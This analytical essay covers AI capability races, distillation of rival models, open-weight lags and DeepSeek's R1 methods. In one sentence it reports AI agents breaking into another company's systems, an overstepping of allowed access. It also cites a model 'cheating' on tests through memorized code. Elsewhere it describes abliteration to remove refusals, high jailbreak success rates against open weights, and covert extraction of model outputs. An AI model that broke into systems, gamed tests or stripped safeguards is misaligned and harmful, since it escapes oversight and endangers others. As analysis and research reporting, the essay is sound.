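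Whether Anthropic held the record in summer 2026 also depends on which edition of Epoch AI's scores is used. In the July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, but by September the revised scores put Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points. The two o1 steps were 6.6 and 6.2 points in the July scores, almost the same as in September, and GPT-5.5 Pro's step was 3.4 points in July and 3.2 in September.

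### Unreleased models

The picture changes more when models that the public could not use are included. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Claude Mythos Preview scored 159.2 on Anthropic's own ECI-style index, but that score is not directly comparable with Epoch's.

scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview scores 161 on Epoch's scale. If that is right, it was about 2.5 points above GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model at the time, when Anthropic's partners got access. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days later and would have been only 0.7 points above Mythos Preview. Anthropic would then have made most of the third-largest step in the public record, and OpenAI the rest.

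OpenAI's early reasoning models raise a similar problem. The company announced o3 on December 20, 2024, three days after releasing the version of o1 that Epoch scored, but did not release o3 to the public until April 2025. The released version scored 4.4 points higher than o1, though the December version may have been different. Still, OpenAI's staff had a successor to o1 for almost all of the 98 days that o1 held the public record.

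## How much do fast followers depend on the leaders' models?

Deleting one company's models from the record assumes that its rivals learned nothing from it. If followers depend heavily on the leaders' models and methods, a leader that holds back slows them down too, but if followers can manage without those models and methods, they will keep advancing whatever the leader does.

Most of the evidence is about Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese companies have far less compute than the leading American labs, and many people in the US think distillation is the main reason the lag is still so short.

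### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants to make its model better at repairing software. It sends thousands of repair tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and collects the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it is available. The reasoning is especially valuable because it contains the steps that led to the answer. The developer discards bad examples, such as code that fails its tests, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest.

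The student learns one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum shrinks as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

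This differs from the original technique of 2015, in which the student learned the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Companies don't show customers those probabilities, so in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data, meaning text a model has written.

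After imitation, the developer usually adds reinforcement learning. A student that has already imitated a good teacher solves more of the practice problems, so it has more successes to learn from. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the teacher can also grade the student's attempts, which is useful when a task has no simple right answer. But a follower can't get the attempts themselves from someone else's model, because the student has to produce them, and Lambert points out that this takes most of the computation.

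Developers routinely distil their own large models (the "teachers") into smaller, cheaper ones (the "students"). Distillation is called adversarial when the teacher's owner forbids it. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, objects that US companies are treating a widely accepted technique as theft. Distillation has the same effect on the student's abilities whether or not the teacher's owner allows it.

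### What DeepSeek's experiments found

DeepSeek tested the technique with its own reasoning model, R1, as the teacher. The students were versions of Qwen2.5, a family of smaller models from Alibaba. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
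| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has many more parameters in total, so even the largest student is much smaller than R1.

The distilled models came much closer to R1 on some benchmarks than on others. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 4.5 percentage points below R1 on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA. Epoch AI calculated that distillation let these models reach their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than usual, and that the saving on MATH was orders of magnitude larger.

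A developer that judged distillation by MATH alone would therefore expect too much of it. Looking at a wider range of tasks, Epoch AI guessed that distillation makes a follower's compute several times as effective, though it called the evidence patchy. It also warned that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

The technique doesn't need an enormous amount of data. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, by Epoch AI's account.

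### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

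The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February report. Anthropic named seven Chinese labs in all.

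Alibaba seems to have continued after Anthropic complained. In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. If the two counts cover the same activity, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after June 5.

Lambert estimated that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which made the February total 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same rate, Alibaba's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. Both amounts are far more than DeepSeek's experiments required. But not every exchange was a training example. Infobae reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its replies as their own.

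All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that US agencies have made similar accusations, but that the disclosures don't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The disclosures do establish that several companies thought distillation was worth a great deal of effort, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much weaker the resulting models would have been without them.

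### Can the leaders stop it?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and run classifiers (programs that flag suspicious use) to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for some types of accounts, and it shares warning signs with other labs and cloud companies.

Both companies claim that their safeguards have large effects. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Anthropic has early evidence that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI found that testers' attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

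Cutting the data by 90% would also reduce the benefit by less than 90%. Alibaba would still have had about 15 million exchanges, roughly as many as Anthropic found in all of its February investigation. After a 99% cut it would have had 1.5 million, which by Lambert's estimate is at least 15 billion tokens. Since about 4 billion were enough to distil R1, the quality of the data that gets through may matter more than the quantity. Hiding a model's reasoning lowers that quality, most of all in mathematics, where the final answer may be a single number. It protects programming less well, because customers have to see the code.

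### Other ways to follow a leader

ChinaTalk prefers the term *drafting*, which comes from cycling, where riders save energy by staying close behind another rider. The term covers distillation and everything else a follower gains from being behind.

Some of these gains come from waiting. Leading labs pay high prices for new datasets and for training environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks used to train models. Suppliers often sell similar material to other companies some months later for much less. In ChinaTalk's example, a lab that waits pays a tenth of the price for the same training and can spend the savings on something else.

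Followers also learn which methods work. They can read research papers, hire a leader's staff, hear rumours or work backwards from what a company has announced. Knowing that a result is possible helps too, because a company is more willing to spend money on a method that has succeeded elsewhere. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Stealing secrets or the model itself would be faster.

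Epoch AI doubts that copying methods alone could make up for having a tenth of the compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to do most of the research themselves, despite the leaders' discoveries. Leaders can also copy from followers, particularly when followers publish their work.

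### How many months is it worth?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated how much distillation reduces the US lead over Chinese AI labs. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from an estimate that the top US labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute, IFP calculated that this gap should give the US a lead of about 13 months. It then used evidence such as the R1 experiments to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months.

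The arithmetic becomes clearer in terms of *effective compute*, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. A factor of 16 is four doublings. If four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25, so

$$\text{lead in months} \approx 3.25 \times \log_2(\text{ratio of effective compute})$$

Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, so IFP's estimate implies that distillation makes a Chinese lab's compute go four times as far. This fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold gain, although both rely partly on the same experiments. The remaining lag of 6.5 months is close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured.

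Fairly small changes to the inputs would eliminate that agreement. If the US labs had ten times as much compute instead of 16 times, the formula would give a lead of 10.8 months, and distillation would need to explain only about four months. ChinaTalk's author also thinks the real lag is about two months longer than the measured lag, because American companies keep their best models private for longer. With a nine-month lag and IFP's 13-month lead, distillation would again account for about four months.

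Lambert is more sceptical. Writing after the February disclosure, he thought the data MiniMax and Moonshot had collected could meaningfully improve their models, but he didn't consider distillation crucial or its effect easy to express as months of lag. Using another model's answers well is a research problem in itself, and training on them sometimes makes the student model worse. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The September figures weaken that last point, but not his argument that the best models now need large amounts of reinforcement learning, which followers must do themselves.

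Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also rejects the idea that Chinese progress would largely stop without American models. He thinks a leader's outputs give a new reasoning model a very good start but are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. At the other extreme, Anthropic has suggested that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and evasion of US chip export controls. Anthropic would benefit from both policies.

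A clean test of how much distillation helps Chinese models is almost impossible, because somebody would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing existing models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well in programming and worse on abstract puzzles, but that might be because programming is easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about it.

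### An equation for catching up

The economist Li Gan has modelled followers in a different way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning everything it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the speed of the follower's own research is constant, the equation is

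$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

where $F$ is the leader's capability, $F_B$ is the follower's, $a$ is what the follower's own research adds each month, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes. Gan's full version also lets research speed up as models improve and chips accumulate.

As an invented example, suppose the leaders' best model scores 100 and the follower's scores 92 on a scale like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each month, the follower's own research adds 0.4 points and diffusion closes 10% of the gap. Diffusion therefore adds 0.8 points in the first month, for a total gain of 1.2. If the leaders' best model also gains 1.2 points a month, the gap stays at 8 points indefinitely, a lag of nearly seven months.

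The table shows what happens over a year if something changes at the start. Each row applies the same rule month by month.

| Change at the start of the year | Best leading model after 12 months | Follower after 12 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114.4 | 106.4 | 8.0 |
| Leaders advance at half speed | 107.2 | 103.5 | 3.7 |
| Leaders stop | 100.0 | 100.6 | -0.6 |
| Follower can't learn from leaders | 114.4 | 96.8 | 17.6 |

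When the leaders stop, the follower slows down as well. It gains 8.6 points in the year instead of 14.4, because it has less and less left to learn. It needs about 11 months to catch up, although it was less than seven months behind. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

where $G_0$ is the gap when the leader stops. With these numbers it is $\ln(3)/0.1$, or 11.0 months.

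The equation also gives rough estimates of how pass-through grows as a release ages. If a leader raises the frontier by one extra point, the follower absorbs 27% of that point after three months, 47% after six and 72% after a year, as long as it remains behind.

In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan says that nobody has measured the 81% share. It follows from assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In the version with constant research speed and the same catch-up time, the share would fall to 58% if the lag were eight months and rise to 94% if it were four. If Chinese labs would catch a stationary leader sooner than Gan assumes, they also depend less on diffusion.

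Gan and IFP therefore imply different futures for a follower that can no longer learn from the leaders. On IFP's figures, it would fall to about 13 months behind and then keep pace if the ratio of its compute to the leaders' stayed the same. In Gan's model, it would keep falling further behind because its own research is much slower than the leader's. If the new protections against distillation work, the lag over the next year or two should give some indication of which is closer to the truth, although the other kinds of drafting would continue.

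### What happens if leaders delay their releases?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk used this kind of reasoning to challenge a common objection to American caution, that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. Suppose drafting is worth about six months to the Chinese labs. If every US lab kept its new models private for an extra six months, the newest material the Chinese labs could learn from would be six months older. ChinaTalk concluded that the true gap, which includes unreleased models, would probably stay the same and might grow.

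The example above gives a similar result if the leaders keep training at their usual speed. For the first six months the public frontier stays at 100 and the follower closes the gap to 2.4 points, so outsiders would see it almost catch up. But by then the leaders' private models have reached 107.2, which puts the follower 9.6 points behind the internal frontier, further than when the delay began. Once the leaders start to release their six-month-old models, the public gap slowly returns to 8 points and the internal gap grows towards 15.2.

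Delaying a model's release holds followers back less if the methods behind it leak. Based on IFP's figures, a long delay may also add little. If compute alone would keep Chinese labs within 13 months of the internal frontier, a delay of six or seven months already removes nearly all the benefit of distillation. A longer delay would mostly help the labs catch up with the public frontier.

Delaying a release may also matter less if followers aren't learning from the newest models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says that only one distillation case involved Claude Fable or a model of the Mythos class, Anthropic's strongest. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, found it too well protected and switched to Claude Opus 4.6. That model was several months old by then, so delaying the next release wouldn't have stopped Zhipu from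 using it.

### What one lab can withhold

ChinaTalk's argument is about the American labs as a group. One lab has much less influence, because followers can learn from the others.

Suppose the example has two leading labs, one at 100 and the other at 98. The first stops, while the second continues to gain 1.2 points a month and passes 100 within two months. After a year the follower is at 105.1, which is 1.3 points lower than if both labs had continued, compared with 5.8 points lower when every leader stopped. However long the first lab waits, this can lower the follower's score by at most 2 points, because the first lab was only 2 points ahead of the second. In most lead changes since 2024, the leader's margin over the second lab was small, as it was with Claude Fable 5.

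There is good evidence that followers can choose which leader's models to distil. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all detected attempts by Chinese companies to distil their models. Followers can also switch models quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Switching to another company's model would require new accounts and some new testing, but probably not many months of work. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has absorbed a skill, others can distil it from that company's models.

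A lab has more influence while it is clearly the best at something. In February 2026, Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 was better than any other model at carrying out long tasks with software tools, one of the skills the distillers wanted. If Anthropic had withheld the model, the distillers would have had to use a weaker teacher for those tasks. But Lambert expected the advantage to fade over the next few months as other models improved, so withholding it would have caused only a limited delay.

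### Could a follower overtake its teacher?

A follower can change the largest frontier step only if it uses what it has learned to go past the leader.

In Gan's equation, diffusion alone can't put the follower ahead, because it falls to zero as the gap closes. The follower overtakes the leader only if its own research advances faster than the leader does, which in the example means the leader gains less than 0.4 points a month. Epoch AI similarly concludes that copying methods and training on a rival's outputs mainly help a company catch up, and that only its own discoveries could put it in front. But catching up this way leaves it closer to the frontier when it makes such a discovery.

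A student can be better than its teacher, however. Lambert's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was ahead of the larger Claude Opus at the time. He attributes much of its lead to distillation from versions of Opus inside Anthropic. This is possible because the student's developer can keep only the teacher's best answers, add better data and use reinforcement learning to improve on them. The student could also learn mathematics from one leader and programming from another. Lambert considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese lab will pass the American frontier this way.

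Sonnet had advantages that a rival's student model would lack, because Anthropic had full access to the teacher model and plenty of compute. Distillation also becomes less useful as a developer's own resources grow. Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 400* a large set of experiments on models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, in which ordinary training always beat distillation once the student had enough data or compute. Those models were small by current standards, but the result suggests distillation is mostly a substitute for resources that a leader already has.

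A follower could also use the leader's model to do research. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and work on model designs. If a leader develops three generations of models, each of which helps to build the next, and then sells access to the third, a follower could use it to develop a fourth without having developed the first two. This could allow a much larger jump than imitation, and the diffusion equation doesn't include it.

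But the leader also has the third model, has usually had it for longer, and has more chips to run it on. The leader can also keep its best research model to itself, as Epoch AI notes, or limit how much outsiders may use it. A follower with a sixteenth of the compute would need to make far better use of the same model.

A rival is a much greater threat to the leader if it has as much compute. Gan calculates that such a rival, starting six months behind, would take 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that stopped. For a cautious American lab, the rivals that come closest to matching its compute are the other large American labs, which have the least need to distil its models.

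## What do open-weight releases change?

Several companies that trail the American labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, publish the weights of their best models. If one lab withholds a new model, people may soon be able to download something nearly as good.

### What downloading a model allows

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can look for misuse, ban accounts, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files and run them on private machines. But open weights also let users keep their data private and adapt the model. No provider can change or discontinue it, and some safety research is only possible with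 the weights.

People with the weights can also train the model further. Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu said that both use the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the later stages of training. Another company with good enough data and training environments might have made similar gains from the published GLM-5.2, without paying to train a large model from scratch.

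The same access lets people remove safeguards. They can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. One method, *abliteration*, finds the pattern inside the model that produces refusals and suppresses it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used this method on GLM-5.3 and that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

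Many attackers wouldn't need to alter the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 with its safeguards in place. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious questions but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

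Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag in early 2026 rests on a generous test of when an open-weight model has caught up with an older leader. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of those recalculations.

An earlier study by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The newer estimate of 8 points has a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which includes the earlier figure, so the two studies are weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

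AISI compared models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. Attacking one network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows AISI's results for GLM-5.2 alongside other estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch's separate cybersecurity index.

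| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's tests, overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI's tests, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
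| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its tests of models from most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model it tested, was five months behind on the short tasks. But on the 32-step network it did worse than a seven-month-old Anthropic model that wasn't itself at the frontier, so its lag there was probably more than seven months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

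The measured lag can depend more on which index is used than on which model is tested. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with more than four months on Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index gives over half its weight to short programming problems and tasks that use software tools, where Chinese models do well.

Most of these figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't train towards, as on public ones. If that applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. However, people who run private tests sometimes use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting can lower those models' scores.

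### A large step for people without access

An open-weight model that trails the frontier makes no frontier step. It can still greatly increase what people can do without safeguards. If $O$ is the capability of the best earlier open-weight model, then the *step in unsafeguarded access* is

$$\max(0,\ C_{\text{new}} - O)$$

Kimi K3 did not raise the frontier, but it scored 6.3 points above Moonshot's previous best model. It therefore raised the level of capability available without safeguards by up to 6.3 points. The increase was smaller if GLM-5.2 had already scored above Moonshot's previous best. A 6.3-point step would be about as large as the frontier steps of the first o1 models.

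The overall score does not show how cybersecurity capabilities changed. In July, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint UK and US test, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The larger step came a month later with GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On an internal Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program 4% of the time, while GLM-5.2 had never succeeded.

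GLM-5.3 offered little new to Anthropic's partners, who had used Mythos Preview since April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before comparable models became widely available. Before GLM-5.3, an attacker without access to Mythos Preview had to rely on GLM-5.2 or get around a closed model's safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

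Testers other than Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 realistic attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, which was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In a separate test on open-source programs, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. This suggests that some tests exaggerate how well a model can find unfamiliar flaws. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

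The harm is less clear. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) recounts Nathan Lambert's objection that, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often don't know which tools an attacker used.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A critic quoted in the article replied that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

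A closed lab's small steps do little to shrink the jumps between open-weight releases. Anthropic could release ten slightly better models between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and people who rely on downloadable models would still face the same jump. Its size depends on how often open-weight developers publish and how much they improve each time. Those developers can also be cautious. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, though it couldn't take them back once they were released.

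### What one cautious lab can still control

Open-weight models set a minimum level of capability that is available to everyone. If the frontier model scores 100 on some capability scale and the best open-weight model scores 92, a lab that withdrew all its models would still leave everyone with access to a model that scores 92. The lab's caution affects only capability above that minimum, which rises with each better open-weight release.

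Open-weight releases also give newcomers a higher starting point. Suppose the frontier is at 100, and a new company could build a model at 80 by itself, then add 12 points with further training. It would reach only 92. If it started from the open-weight model at 92, the same further training would take it to 104, raising the frontier by 4. Gaining 12 points from 92 would probably be harder than gaining 12 from 80, though. DeepSeek's R1 gained 6.6 points over the model it was built on. A gain of that size would leave a newcomer just behind the frontier if the open-weight model trailed by 8 points, but ahead if it trailed by 4.

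The effect of delaying a release depends on which event lets open-weight developers start catching up. Suppose a lab finishes a model with a capability level of 106 in January, when the best public model is at 100, and delays its release by six months. Suppose also that open-weight models trail by four months. The table shows four possibilities.

| What happens elsewhere | Open-weight model reaches 106 | Compared with the lab's July release |
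|---|---|---|
| Another lab releases a model at 106 in January | May | 2 months earlier |
| Another lab releases a model at 106 in March | July | Same month |
| Nobody else releases one, and open-weight developers need a public model to learn from | November | 4 months later |
| Nobody else releases one, but open-weight developers get there four months after the lab did | May | 2 months earlier |

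In the first case, the lab can give defenders early access for four months before attackers have a downloadable equivalent. During the last two months of the delay, the public can use an unsafeguarded model at 106 but not the cautious lab's version. The delay is most useful in the third case, where it also holds back the open-weight developers.

The fourth case is the worst for the cautious lab. If nobody releases anything between 100 and 106, the open-weight model raises the frontier 6 points at once in May, without enforceable safeguards, and the lab's July release adds nothing. The lab could have reduced that step to 2 points by releasing models at 102 and 104 first, as long as those releases didn't help the open-weight developers much.

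The forward-looking gap may also be longer than four months. In July, scaling01 projected that Zhipu would reach Mythos Preview's overall level almost nine months after Mythos Preview launched, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. But Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench after little more than four months. A lab that delays a model because of one dangerous skill therefore needs an estimate of the gap for that skill.

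### What if every lab published its findings at once?

Open publication could also make labs advance more slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, and none can get ahead.

In Gan's model, $N$ labs choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research during takeoff. Let $z$ be the average share they spend. More research ends the takeoff period sooner, at time $T(z)$, but can raise $H(z)$, the total danger of catastrophe along the way. With a shared frontier, each lab's expected payoff is

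$$U = e^{-H(z)}\, e^{-rT(z)} \left(\frac{\Pi}{N} + B\right)$$

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe occurs. The second discounts later rewards at a monthly rate $r$. $\Pi$ is the commercial prize for winning the race, and $B$ is what each lab's business is worth without that prize. Every lab has the same $1/N$ chance of winning, however much research it does.

If one lab does slightly more research, the average $z$ rises by $1/N$ of that amount. The danger and the finishing time both change in proportion, so the $1/N$ cancels when the lab compares them. It stops adding research where

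$$V(z) = r$$

Here $V$ is how much one more month of delay lowers the total danger $H$. A single rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff leads to the same condition. Without publication, a lab has a reason to go faster, because it might win the prize and its own research accounts for only part of the shared danger. In Gan's illustrative numbers, immediate publication would lower the share of compute that three competing labs spend on capability research from 50% to 0.06%.

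In the earlier two-lab model, full publication would mean a pass-through of 1, which leaves B's jump unchanged if B's own advance $b$ is fixed. Gan argues that $b$ would fall, because B would gain no lead by advancing. This result concerns pace more than step size, although labs that published every finding immediately would also have no hidden advances to release together.

Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal. Gan points out that any delay before publication gives a lab a head start and restores part of the contest. In his calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, a four-month head start would raise them by about 35%. A lab that publishes its weights may also keep private the research behind them, including its data and methods, so rivals can use the model without learning how to make the next one.

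Most developers that release open weights today are also behind the leading labs. The American labs with the strongest models keep them closed, so they can still win customers by getting ahead. If only one of those labs published everything, its rivals would get its findings and could keep their own secret.

Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without sharing theirs. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control over AI, so the model doesn't count harm people might do with freely available AI systems. Publishing everything could slow the labs down and still give attackers a series of large steps in the capabilities they can use without safeguards.

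## Can a surprise entrant leap past everyone, and did DeepSeek do so?

A *surprise entrant* is a developer that nobody expected to be near the frontier until it released a model close to it. DeepSeek is the best-known case. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a Chinese fund that trades using mathematical models, and according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China*, the company put research ahead of making money. In January 2025 it released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. People were surprised by how capable R1 was, how little it seemed to have cost, and who had built it, but only the surprise about capability is directly relevant to the frontier step.

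### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, an ordinary language model from December 2024. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model that contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which saves a great deal of calculation. DeepSeek had already used this design in V2, along with a way to compress what the model stores about earlier text. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek improved on V2 by finding a better way to spread the work evenly among the experts, training the model to predict more than one token ahead, and doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which nobody had shown to work for such a large model.

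R1 was new in how it learned to reason. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a preliminary model, R1-Zero, for which DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples and went straight from V3's basic training to reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. Training then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

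$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The model becomes more likely to write answers with a positive $A_i$ and less likely to write those with a negative one. If four of the 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for the correct answers and about −0.6 for the others. The usual method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing the answers with one another makes that second model unnecessary.

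R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not explicitly taught it to do either. R1-Zero was built on V3, whose training text already contained a lot of written-out reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added readable examples, more general training data and further reinforcement learning.

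| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider (code editing) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
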